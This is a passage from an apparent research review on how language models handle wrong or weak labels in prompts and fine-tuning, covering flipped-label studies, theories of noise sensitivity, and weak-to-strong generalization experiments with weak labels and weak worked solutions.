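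The group also replaced the label words with "foo" and "bar". Like Pan and colleagues, who used arbitrary symbols, they found that large models did much better than small ones. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM did better than guessing only at its largest size, 540 billion parameters.

Kossen and colleagues dispute the claims that large models can override what they learned in pretraining and that small models do not respond to flipped labels. In their experiments, smaller models also changed their predictions when the labels were flipped. Large models learned the flipped mapping well enough to beat guessing, but then stopped improving and remained less certain than with normal labels. Telling the model that the labels were flipped helped at first, but made no difference once the prompt contained many examples. With the labels A and B, which have no natural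 link to the task, models learned either assignment equally easily. The two groups differ mainly over how complete an override has to be to count as one, since text-davinci-002 did not reverse all its answers either.

The order of the examples also mattered. When the labels switched halfway through a prompt, from normal to flipped or the reverse, the model's predictions leaned towards the later mapping. A weak labeller's last few examples may therefore influence the model more than the first few.

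These results show that greater capability can be a risk when the examples are wrong. When every label in the prompt is flipped, a small model that labels 70% of reviews correctly and ignores the examples would beat text-davinci-002 by more than 45 points. The larger model has learned more about sentiment, but it is also better at detecting the rule behind the labels, and here it follows that rule instead of applying what it learned in training. A labeller who misses sarcasm also makes errors that follow a rule. A model that can learn an arbitrary link between reviews and "foo" from 32 examples might learn this rule too.

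However, flipping every label is an extreme case. On the Bayesian account, 32 consistently reversed labels are overwhelming evidence for the reversed task, but labels that are right 60% of the time still favour the right task over its reverse. The flipped-label results show that large models can imitate a bad labeller, but not how often they would imitate an ordinary one.

### A theory of sensitivity to noise

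Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a mathematical explanation for the effect of size. They study a one-layer attention network trained on linear regression, much like the one von Oswald and colleagues used. The network's size, r, limits how many directions in the input it can use. An optimally trained small network uses only the r directions along which inputs vary most, while a larger one also uses directions along which they vary less.

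Suppose the correct answer depends only on the directions that the small network already covers. A larger network of size r′ then has an extra squared error of about

((r′ − r) / M) × (S + σ²)

where M is the number of examples in the prompt, S is the variance of the correct labels, and σ² is the variance of the noise added to them. As an invented example, let S and σ² both be 1, and compare networks of size 4 and 12. With 16 examples the extra error is 1, as large as the variance of the correct labels themselves. With 160 examples it is 0.1. The larger network does worse because it fits chance patterns in directions that have nothing to do with the answer. If some of those directions did matter, it would gain from using them, and the gain could outweigh the extra noise.

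In a film review, the small network's directions might correspond to plain words of praise and blame, and the larger network's extra directions to length, genre or the use of "just". A wrong label can create a false link to any of these features. The group found a similar result for a two-layer network, with size measured by the number of attention heads, the components that move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones.

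They also tested Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on five tasks, with 16 examples. As the share of flipped labels rose, the larger models lost more accuracy than the smaller ones, in both base and chat versions. In another test, they inserted an irrelevant sentence beside each review. Attention in the last layer of Llama 2 13B stayed mainly on the review, while Llama 2 70B's was spread over both.

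The theory explains only some of the experimental results. It assumes label noise that is independent from one label to the next and averages zero, which makes predictions less accurate without systematically reversing them. A model has to learn the reversed mapping to fall as far below chance as text-davinci-002 did. The extra error in the formula shrinks as the number of examples grows, but the formula covers only labellers whose errors are random.

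### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

Instruction tuning also changes how closely a model follows the labels in its examples. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version of the same model fine-tuned on tasks phrased as instructions. With every label flipped, the base models' accuracy fell below chance, but no Flan-PaLM model's did. Flan-PaLM was still better at learning the "foo" and "bar" mappings, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. The researchers concluded that instruction tuning improved the ability to learn a mapping but strengthened the reliance on familiar label meanings even more.

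Training a model to follow instructions does not always give this protection. OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, but that model was the clearest case of following flipped labels. The group could not isolate the effect of the training because OpenAI had not published enough about how its models differed.

Symbol tuning, a different kind of fine-tuning, pushes models the other way. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-PaLM on prompts that had no instructions and used arbitrary symbols as labels, so the model could work out each task only from how inputs were paired with labels. The training used 22 datasets and about 30,000 symbols. Their flipped-label test flipped the labels of both the examples and the test items, so a high score here means the model followed the examples.

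Symbol tuning raised that score by 26.5 points for the model with 8 billion parameters and by about 34 points for the ones with 62 and 540 billion, even though none of the training prompts contained flipped labels. Average performance was still no better than guessing, so the models had largely stopped following the labels' normal meanings but did not reliably follow the reversed ones. The training also lowered the smallest model's accuracy on ordinary prompts with instructions and natural labels from 63.9% to 57.6%, while the larger models improved slightly.

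Developers can therefore make a model more or less responsive to labels. Symbol tuning makes a model follow new labeling conventions more readily, which helps when unusual labels are deliberate but also makes the model more likely to reproduce labeling mistakes.

### Flipped labels in newer models

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and eight classification tasks. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 69.5% accuracy with no examples. Eight correctly labeled examples raised this by about 10 points, to 79.3%, and eight examples with inverted labels lowered it by about 17 points, to 52.8%. The table shows how accuracy on SST-2, measured against the true labels, changed with the number of inverted labels.

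| Model | No examples | 8 correct | 1 inverted | 4 inverted | 8 inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 90.5% | 91.9% | 78.5% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.4% | 92.5% | 86.6% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 84.2% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 80.7% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.8% | 94.0% | 92.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.1% | 90.7% | 87.0% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
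| Gemma 3 12B | 89.6% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 73.0% | 63.0% |

The paper's main claim, that small models cannot flip their labels, rests on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. This rate is the share of predictions that match both the true label and its inverted version. Those two labels always differ, so the rate would be zero even for a model that reversed every answer, and it is not evidence of what models can do.

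With two possible labels, every wrong answer agrees with the inverted examples. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B followed the inverted labels on 62.6% of SST-2 items, and Mistral 7B did so on 63% of another set of film reviews. Some small models therefore scored clearly below chance, which the small models of 2023 seldom did. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is much more capable than one of the same size from 2022, so the tendency to follow wrong labels may depend more on capability than on parameter count.

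The results also support the earlier finding about instruction tuning. With eight inverted examples, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate than the base version on six of the eight tasks. Model size had no simple effect within the Gemma family, although the largest of its three models lost the most accuracy on SST-2 when inverted examples replaced correct ones.

One task reproduced the surprising result from 2022. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, and with no examples it was right only 40.6% of the time. Eight examples with inverted labels raised this to 71.6%, not far below the 78.4% it reached with correct labels. When a model does badly on a task without examples, showing it how the task works can help more than the wrong labels hurt.

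Most of the accuracies in the table were still falling at eight examples, so short prompts cannot show where the decline ends. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues found that a large model that accepts very long prompts did badly on flipped sentiment labels after a few examples, but came close to its normal accuracy on the flipped task after many more. The plateau that Kossen and colleagues observed may therefore be partly due to their models' shorter prompts. Krishna Kumar cites the many-shot paper for the claim that smaller models struggle to override label meanings even with hundreds of examples.

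### Wrong answers in written text

Classification helps a model because there are only a few possible answers, all of them appear in the prompt, and even a wrong label is a valid answer. None of this is guaranteed when the model has to write its answer. In *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B on six text-generation tasks, covering questions, reading comprehension and code. They replaced a share of the example answers with either answers from a different task (irrelevant noise) or wrong but plausible answers written by GPT-4 (relevant noise). Relevant noise is closer to what a weak demonstrator would produce.

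| Task | Correct answers | 60% irrelevant | 60% relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (general questions) | 14.5 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| WebQ (general questions) | 20.4 | 4.8 | 13.5 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 56.5 | 26.2 | 42.0 |
| SCIQ (science reading) | 68.2 | 28.2 | 49.5 |
| GeoQuery (code) | 28.0 | 14.1 | 26.3 |
| NL2Bash (code) | 27.9 | 9.0 | 26.3 |

With irrelevant noise, Llama 2 7B kept between 24% and 50% of its normal score. A model that imitated the mixture in its prompt, answering properly 40% of the time and off topic otherwise, would keep 40%, so the losses were about as large as imitation would produce. Plausible errors did less damage. The model kept about three quarters of its score on the two reading tasks and nearly all of it on the code tasks, but less than half on NQ. Gao and colleagues suggest that a plausible wrong answer still helps the model recognise the task.

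In some cases the model copied the example's answer word for word. One example paired a question about the smallest unit of an organ with the answer "Earth" instead of "Cells". When then asked for the smallest units of living things, the model also answered "Earth". When the example's answer was "tissues", the model answered "tissues".

This makes it risky to search a large collection for the examples most similar to the new question, as many systems do, even though similar examples usually help. On GeoQuery, they scored 44.2 against 28.0 for randomly chosen ones when all the answers were correct, but 10.0 against 14.1 with 60% irrelevant noise. In classification, too, noise barely hurt with randomly chosen examples but clearly hurt with similar ones. A model can easily reuse the answer to a nearly identical question, whether or not that answer is right. Eight noisy examples generally did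 worse than two.

One remedy uses the model's own knowledge to screen the examples. It compares each example's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, with that of similar examples. If the perplexity is relatively high, the method substitutes a similar example with lower perplexity. On SCIQ, with irrelevant answers in 60% of the examples, this raised the score for similarity-based selection from 29.3 to 48.1. The gain was smaller, from 49.5 to 56.3, for plausible errors, which raise perplexity less. The method relies on most answers in the collection being correct, and it gained only about a point when 90% were wrong.

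The group tested written tasks on models from 2022 and 2023, and newer models may copy less. But the results differ so much from those on classification that a model's ability to handle wrong examples in a labelling task does not show that it can handle them in a written one.

### Correct examples that lower accuracy

A prompt with no errors can also mislead a model. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited the inputs of examples and made sure every label was still correct. In one sentiment example, a writer who can say that a film is wonderful becomes one who "can't say" so, and the label changes from positive to negative. They left the test sentences unchanged and stated in each prompt that the task was sentiment analysis.

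Llama 2 7B was right 96.4% of the time when given 32 normal examples from SST-2, but only 56.9% of the time when given 32 edited ones, which is not much better than guessing. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. In a control, replacing examples with neutral statements of fact, such as one about the sun rising in the east, lowered accuracy only slightly. The edited examples must therefore have done something more specific than distract the models from the task.

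This probably happened because the examples fitted more than one rule. The edited sentences all fit "label by what the writer means", but they also fit a rule close to "label by the opposite of the most emotional word". The two rules give different labels to plain sentences like those in the test. Similarly, examples made up of plain reviews leave it ambiguous how to label a sarcastic one. Qiu and colleagues describe the ambiguity in Bayesian terms, with the edited examples shifting the model towards a different hypothesis about how to read the query.

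Larger models did better here, whereas they did worse with flipped labels. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models, both from 2026, were almost unaffected, while smaller models in the same families lost accuracy when most of the examples were edited. The two results are compatible. A model that follows the examples more closely moves further from the intended rule when every label is flipped, because the rule then fits none of them. When every label is correct, the rule fits all the examples, and a capable model is more likely to find it. If a labeller were right on most items and wrong on some, the two effects would oppose each other, and neither experiment shows which would be stronger.

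The losses were smaller on harder tasks. In logic problems, the group added distracting facts to the examples and shuffled the premises, but left the reasoning and the answers unchanged. On the hardest problems, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below the 53.0% it scored with no examples. Llama 3.1 70B lost about 5 points, and Qwen3.5 27B lost half a point.

The position of the edited examples mattered for some models. When 28 of the 32 sentiment examples were edited, Llama 2 7B scored 72.9% with them in random positions but 58.1% with them last, next to the query. Llama 3.1 8B instead did worse when the edited examples came first. These tests change many examples at once, so they don't measure how much harm one bad example does. Later experiments on rule inference address this by corrupting a single example at a time.

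## Experiments with labels from a weaker model

A weaker model's mistakes fall on the items that are hard for it, so they follow a pattern that researchers do not reproduce when they randomize or flip labels themselves. Burns and colleagues provide most of the direct evidence on what a stronger model does with a weaker model's labels. They fine-tuned the stronger model on these labels in most of their experiments, but in one they put the labels in its prompt.

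### Five weak labels in a prompt

The supervisors and students were all base models with GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and their pretraining compute varied by seven orders of magnitude. Burns and colleagues made a supervisor by fine-tuning a small model on gold labels for half of a dataset, then used its predictions on the other half as the weak labels.

The prompting test covered seven tasks made up of yes-or-no questions: two on reading comprehension, three on ethical judgement, one on social situations and one on science. In the science task, SciQ, the prompt began with an instruction to respond with 1 if a proposed answer was correct and 0 otherwise, followed by five examples with the supervisor's labels. Because the instruction already described the task, the examples had less to add than those in the film-review prompt, which had no instruction.

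Averaged over the seven tasks, students were less accurate with weak labels than with gold labels, and more accurate when the supervisor was better. Small students did poorly, but they also did poorly with gold labels and with no examples, so their low scores are weak evidence about the effect of wrong labels. The largest students did about as well with five weak labels in the prompt as after ordinary fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels, and sometimes better. Only fine-tuning with an added "confidence loss", explained below, generally did better than prompting with weak labels. Burns and colleagues concluded that prompting can fairly easily elicit what the largest models know about many of these tasks.

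They describe these results as trends and compare the weak prompts with gold prompts and fine-tuning. They do not discuss how the weak prompts compare with zero-shot prompts, so it is unclear how much the five labels added.

Five labels are also a small sample of a supervisor's work, so their accuracy varies widely between prompts. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, about one prompt in six will contain five correct labels, and about as many will contain at least three wrong ones. Five labels also provide little evidence about the kind of mistake the supervisor tends to make. In the hypothetical case of the literal-minded labeller, the model shifted from elicitation to imitation between 8 and 24 examples. The test therefore covers the range in which, on the Bayesian account, weak examples should do the least harm, and its results may not hold for longer prompts.

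### Copied errors in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments are more informative about imitation, because Burns and colleagues measured in them how often students repeated their supervisors' mistakes. Students almost always did better than their supervisors, but the size of the improvement varied widely. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often had a PGR above 50%. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. PGR was only about 10% for reward modelling, which here meant predicting which of two chatbot responses a person would prefer.

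A student can have a positive PGR even when fine-tuning on weak labels has made it less accurate. On the chess puzzles, some students with much weaker supervisors beat those supervisors but were less accurate than a model of the same size with no fine-tuning.

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the reward-modelling task often rose early in training and then fell, well before it had seen every training example once. It was probably learning patterns in the supervisor's errors, since it could not have been memorising individual examples. Stopping training when accuracy peaked, which requires gold labels, raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on that task and about 15 on the language tasks.

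Agreement between student and supervisor is a more direct measure of copying. Let a be the supervisor's accuracy, p the share of its correct labels that the student reproduces, and q the share of its errors that the student reproduces. With two possible labels,

agreement = a·p + (1 − a)·q

student's accuracy = a·p + (1 − a)·(1 − q)

If a supervisor labels a fraction a of the items correctly, a student that reproduced none of its errors could agree with it on at most that fraction. Burns and colleagues often found noticeably higher agreement on all three kinds of task, so the students must have reproduced some errors. In an invented example with two possible answers per item, the supervisor is correct on a = 70% of items, and the student reproduces p = 95% of the correct labels and q = 60% of the errors. The student then agrees with the supervisor on 84.5% of items and is correct on 78.5%.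 Agreement minus accuracy is (1 − a)(2q − 1), so agreement exceeds accuracy only if the student reproduces more than half of the errors.

A student may also make the same errors as its supervisor because the two models have the same weaknesses, rather than because it copied them. Wu, He and colleagues (*CritICL*, 2026) sorted models' wrong answers to maths problems into types and ranked the types by frequency. The ranking for three small Qwen2.5 models combined had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between the Qwen and Llama families was below 0.5. These figures compare types of error, so they do not show that two models fail on the same questions. But the supervisors and students in the 2023 experiments also belonged to one family, so some of their agreement on errors may have had nothing to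 do with the weak labels. Comparing each student with a copy not trained on the weak labels would separate the two causes.

### The confidence loss

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, a term in the training objective that reinforces the student's own predictions even when they contradict the weak labels. In effect, the student trains towards a weighted average of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives "correct" a probability of 0.9, the student leans towards "incorrect", and the student's answer has a weight of 0.75. The target is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225, so the student moves further from the supervisor's label.

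With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Agreement between student and supervisor fell, mainly because students reproduced fewer of the supervisor's errors. In a handful of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, so by the formula above the student reproduced fewer than half of the supervisor's errors. For small students, the loss made results slightly worse. The loss reinforces the student's own answers, so it can only help if those answers are good enough.

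In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) show how much this depends on the task. They fine-tuned Qwen-14B on labels from GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019. The confidence loss raised PGR from 46% to 61% on SciQ. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it lowered PGR from 4% to −11%, so the student ended up less accurate than GPT-2. When the labels came from Qwen-1.8B, a better supervisor, the loss raised PGR on BoolQ from 18% to 33%.

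Fine-tuning on weak labels made the right distinction easier to find inside the strong model, even though the model's answers still contained mistakes copied from those labels. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on gold labels for some of the language tasks. The probes were right 72% of the time on the original strong model and 78% after that model had been fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on gold labels reached 82%. The result fits their idea that supervision works better when the intended concept is more salient, or easier for the model to pick out. In a related test, they first trained students on the text of the reward-modelling data without any preference labels, which raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points.

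### Whether larger models copy less

Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, since the larger students had more capacity to fit the weak labels and were trained to do so. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data. In a synthetic experiment, students generalised better when the errors were made harder to imitate.

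This is compatible with the falling accuracy during training. A large student starts with more knowledge than its supervisor, so it can lose more of it as it learns the supervisor's errors, but it can still end up with fewer of those errors than a small student.

The effect of size in fine-tuning may not carry over to prompts. A fine-tuned student copies an error only after training has changed its weights enough, and a short training run may not do that. Labels in a prompt affect the model's answers without changing its weights, through an ability to learn from examples that improves with size. In the corrupted-label experiments, larger models followed flipped labels and arbitrary symbols more closely than smaller ones did. If the same holds for a weak model's errors, the largest models would copy the most errors.

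There are also reasons to expect less copying. Reversing every label is a simple rule, while a small language model's mistakes may depend on quirks that are as hard to infer from a prompt as they are to fit in training. Documents labelled by small language models must also have been rare in the pretraining text, so the prior probability of such a labeller should be low.

The agreement results cover only fine-tuning, so they don't show whether students copy the supervisor's errors when they learn from examples in context. A direct test would put 5, 50 and 500 weakly labelled examples in the prompts of students of several sizes. It would then count how often each student gives the supervisor's answer on items the supervisor gets wrong, with and without the examples.

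### Two ways the results could be too optimistic

Burns and colleagues note that their student models may have seen many of the tasks in pretraining. Questions much like those in SciQ almost certainly appear in the data, along with people's correct answers. A future model might acquire abilities that no human text demonstrates, and those could be harder to elicit. They conjecture that this pretraining exposure inflates the results of prompting more than those of fine-tuning, because prompting should work especially well on tasks the model already expects to see in text. The Bayesian account also suggests this, since it holds that examples mainly select among tasks the model has already learned.

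They tested part of this concern with image models. The students had been pretrained on images without labels, so pretraining had not included the classification task. AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, supplied the weak labels. The better of the two students reached 64.2% when trained on these labels and 74.9% when trained on gold labels, a PGR of about 42%. Weak supervision can therefore elicit knowledge that was never expressed as labels in pretraining. However, the researchers trained a classifier on top of the student's representations, and such a model cannot be prompted with examples, so the conjecture about prompting is still open.

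The other concern is that future models may copy a human supervisor's errors more readily than the students copied a small model's, because they will have had constant practice at predicting people, whereas the students had no training in predicting what a small model would say. Such a model would switch from elicitation to imitation after fewer examples in a prompt. In fine-tuning, larger students might no longer copy errors less than smaller ones do. Burns and colleagues suggest testing this by having weak human supervisors, such as eight-year-olds, label data for the strongest available models.

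### Later work mostly fine-tunes

No one seems to have published a repeat of the five-example test on models from 2025 or 2026. *Allspark* (2026) sorts later weak-to-strong methods into those that train the strong model and those that leave its weights fixed and guide it while it answers. In the second group, it lists methods such as having the strong model refine a weak model's drafts or revise an answer after a weak model criticizes it, but none that put weakly labelled examples in the prompt. *Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (Liu, Chao and colleagues, 2025) tests prompts without gold labels, but the strong model itself produces the labels.

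The newer fine-tuning results are still useful for judging how much a weak prompt could add. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained student models on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations, using the smallest model in each family as the teacher. The table gives average accuracy over five datasets.

| Student | Teacher | Student before training | Trained on weak labels | Trained on filtered weak labels | Trained on gold labels |
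|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 52.6% | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| OLMo2 7B | 43.1% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2 13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Training on unfiltered weak labels gives Qwen3 14B a PGR of 0.97 and OLMo2 13B a PGR of 0.83, but without training the students would already have had PGRs of 0.78 and 0.81. Measured from the untrained student, weak labels recovered 87% of the possible gain for Qwen3 14B and only 12% for OLMo2 13B. A new prompting experiment with such a weak teacher would therefore need a zero-shot comparison even more than the 2023 experiment did.

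The researchers filtered the labels with a small network, which they call a trust function, that reads the teacher's activations and estimates whether each of its answers is correct. The network was trained on gold labels for a different set of questions. With the Qwen3 teacher, 98% of the labels it kept were correct, so the student was learning from labels that were hardly weak. A prompt needs only a few examples, so a filter for it could be even stricter. Simpler filters may help less. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels on which the supervisor was most confident, which helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. Filtering also tends to keep the easier items, so the remaining examples may be correct but too easy.

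In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a team of Claude agents look for better ways to train Qwen3-4B-Base on labels from a model with half a billion parameters. On a dataset of preferences between chatbot responses, the best human-tuned method reached a PGR of 0.23, and the agents' best method reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. Progress on one pair of models may not transfer to another.

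Another of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, resembles the Bayesian account of in-context learning. It prompts the strong model for its own preferences, estimates which weak labels are unreliable, and combines the two with Bayes' rule to produce better labels for training. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, accuracy rose by only half a point, within the noise. The base model's preferences on those data were too weak to correct the labels, though the researchers suspect that a better way to elicit them would have helped. Their baselines include a carefully optimised zero-shot prompt but no prompt with weakly labelled examples.

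*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that the strong model must already have the relevant knowledge. Its experiments covered hundreds of checkpoints, copies saved at successive stages of pretraining, from two families of open models. Students began to outperform their weak supervisors only after enough pretraining, and the change was fairly abrupt. This probably applies to prompting too, since prompts don't change the model's weights, and it would help explain why the smallest students of 2023 gained so little from examples.

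Labels may also be a poor form of weak supervision for problems that take several steps. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that strong models fine-tuned only on their weak teachers' final answers did worse than those teachers on maths problems. The paper's explanation is that a wrong answer without its reasoning gives the strong model nothing to check, whereas a written solution may contain sound steps even when its result is wrong.

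## Experiments with answers written by a weaker model

A written solution gives a strong model more to work with and more to copy than a label does. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) quote a weak model's solution to a problem from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. In the problem, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The weak model overlooked the word "twice", calculated 10 + 5 = 15 and ended with "The answer is 15", when the right answer is 25.

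Although 15 would be useless as a label, the solution still demonstrates that a short calculation should come first and that a set phrase should introduce the result. The method is also partly right, since John does have five more than some number.

A solution can also reach the right answer through faulty steps. Yang and colleagues took GSM8K solutions where a weak and a strong model agreed on the final answer, and had GPT-4o check the working. Between 88% and 92% of the solutions had the right answer, but only about 73% to 80% had no errors in any step. The check was rough, since on one set of harder problems GPT-4o judged slightly more solutions to be error-free than had the right answer. Still, choosing demonstrations by their final answer will probably put some faulty working in the prompt.

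### Four weak solutions in a prompt

In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues used Llama2-70b, a base model from 2023, as the strong model and Gemma-2b, Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b as the weak ones. They fine-tuned each weak model on 7,000 gold solutions to GSM8K problems and then had it solve another 7,000 problems. For the prompting test, they drew four of these new solutions at random and put them in the strong model's prompt without knowing whether the solutions were right.

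Gemma-2b solved 25.17% of the test problems. With four of its solutions in the prompt, Llama2-70b solved 56.48%. If Gemma-2b was about as accurate on the example problems as on the test problems, four random solutions would include one correct one on average, and nearly a third of such prompts would include none. Llama2-70b was therefore much more accurate than its examples. When fine-tuned on all 7,000 of Gemma-2b's solutions instead, it solved only 29.04%, close to what pure imitation would produce.

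However, Llama2-70b solved only 12.36% of the problems with no examples, or 18.35% when the prompt added "Let's think step by step". Fine-tuning on gold solutions gave about 72%, as calculated from the PGRs in the paper. The four weak solutions recovered 71% of the gap between 18.35% and 72%, and fine-tuning on all the weak solutions recovered 20%. The corresponding PGRs are 0.67 and 0.08.

Four solutions, most of them probably wrong, are unlikely to have taught the model arithmetic. Llama2-70b's zero-shot score must have been far below what the model could do, and the examples showed it what kind of text to write. The base model probably often failed to write a proper worked solution until it had seen one. Bad formatting of the final answer can't be the whole explanation, because the zero-shot test used a second prompt, containing the words "The answer is", to get the result. The first explanation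 counts as elicitation, but it leaves open whether the content of the weak solutions helped or hurt. The paper has no baseline with four gold solutions in the prompt, which would have shown how much the errors lowered the score.

Comparing the three supervisors gives some indirect evidence. Yang and colleagues also prompted Llama2-70b with weak examples to write its own solutions to the 7,000 problems, then fine-tuned it on those solutions.

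| Weak supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Llama2-70b after training on the supervisor's solutions | Llama2-70b after training on its own solutions, written with weak examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 25.2% | 29.0% | 58.6% |
| Llama2-7b | 33.8% | 42.4% | 59.1% |
| Mistral-7b | 59.5% | 61.3% | 62.3% |

Performance closely tracked the quality of the supervisor's solutions when they were used as training data. When they were used only as examples in a prompt, a supervisor more than twice as accurate raised performance by less than four points. Most of the examples' benefit therefore seems not to have depended on their being correct.

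The choice of the four solutions mattered more. A carefully selected set, also written by Gemma-2b, raised the prompted score from 56.48% to 64.06%. Yang and colleagues leave open how to find such a set, which is hard without gold answers.

Newer models may gain less from any worked solution. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that worked examples did not improve the reasoning of recent models such as Qwen2.5 once the researchers corrected for differences in output format. The examples did improve the reasoning of some weaker or older models, possibly including Llama2-70b. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that even high-quality solutions can lower the accuracy of models trained to reason at length.

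### The same answers in different words

Yang and colleagues also used the prompted solutions to filter their training data, keeping only the problems on which the weak model's answer matched that of the prompted strong model. Two models seldom reach the same wrong number by accident, and with Gemma-2b as supervisor, 88% of the matching answers were correct. The strong model can't have copied the wrong answers in the other 12%, because it had not seen the weak model's solutions to those problems. Either something in the problems misled both models, or the four examples had passed on some of the supervisor's tendencies. Agreement with a weak model is poor evidence when both models find the problems difficult. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, only 46% of the matching answers were correct with Llama2-7b as supervisor.

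In the filtered data, each matching problem had two solutions with the same final answer, one by Gemma-2b and one by Llama2-70b. GPT-4o approved the full working about equally often, in 73% and 74% of cases. Yet Llama2-70b reached 42.91% accuracy when trained on Gemma-2b's solutions and 59.21% when trained on its own. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model learns more effectively from text close to what it would write anyway. The wording of a weak model's solution can therefore do harm in training even when the mathematics is as good as the strong model's. Nobody has shown that the same holds for prompts.

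Yang and colleagues then trained the model for a second round and finally taught it to prefer one of two solutions to the same problem. With Gemma-2b as supervisor, this brought the score to 64.52%, compared with 64.06% for the well-chosen prompt, which required no training.

### A harder test where the prompt failed

Weak examples did not have this effect on OlympicArena, a collection of very difficult problems from several subjects. Llama3-70b answered 8.63% of the test questions correctly when its prompt included four solutions by Llama3-8b-instruct. Llama3-8b-instruct itself answered 11.82% correctly with no examples.

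The comparison was uneven because Meta had trained Llama3-8b-instruct to follow instructions, whereas Llama3-70b was a base model that had to work out from the examples what an answer should look like. The results include no zero-shot score for Llama3-70b, so we can't tell whether the weak examples helped it, hurt it or made no difference. The test also had only 313 questions, and the two scores amount to 27 and 37 correct answers, a difference that could well be due to chance.

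Even so, the prompt did much less for Llama3-70b here than it had done for Llama2-70b on arithmetic. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the strong model's limited ability to use its own knowledge. In preliminary tests, prompting brought out most of its ability on the easier problems in GSM8K and MATH, so the OlympicArena problems may have been too hard for it. The examples in its prompt were probably worse, too. If a supervisor is right 12% of the time, 60% of random sets of four of its solutions contain no correct one. Fine-tuning on all 6,020 weak solutions gave 12.46% and the full training method 15.65%, so even the best result was only 12 questions better than the weak model's.

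### A theory of rewriting weak answers

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo et al., 2024) proposes using a prompt to improve a weaker model's answers before training a stronger model on them. One of its experiments tries to make GPT-3.5 answer like a pirate without telling it to. The examples come from weaker models such as Falcon-7B, which the researchers did tell to play a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in "The Left Handed Gun", Falcon-7B answered in pirate speech but wrongly named John Wayne. GPT-3.5 then received the same question, preceded by weak pirate answers to other questions as examples. It also answered in pirate speech, but correctly named Paul Newman.

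The theory simplifies the mixture formula of the Bayesian account by treating each task, or concept, as a linear function. Under concept k, the answer to a question x is βₖ·x plus noise of variance σ², and the strong model uses this concept with probability αₖ when the prompt contains no examples. The vectors βₖ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. One of them, β₀, represents the target concept, such as answering as a well-informed pirate. The weak model also applies the target concept, but badly. It may use a distorted vector b in place of β₀, which biases its answers, or it may add extra noise of variance τ².

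The central assumption is that the target lies in the convex hull of the concepts the strong model already has, meaning that it is a weighted average of them, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. In the pirate case, all the weight is on a single concept. The strong model can already answer correctly as a pirate, so steering only has to change the weights. Without some such assumption the problem has no solution, because nothing in the data would distinguish the teacher's errors from the task. The assumption makes it possible to correct the weak answers, which generally lie outside the region of answers that mixtures of the strong model's concepts could give. Moving them to the nearest point in that region removes much of the error, which no mixture of the concepts would produce.

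Fine-tuning on the weak answers directly does not exploit this. Somerstep and colleagues describe it as a compromise between the weak answers and the strong model's default behaviour. Let w be the weight on the weak answers, between 0 and 1, and let c = b·β₀ measure how well the teacher's vector lines up with the target. Up to a constant factor, the expected error for a biased teacher is then at least

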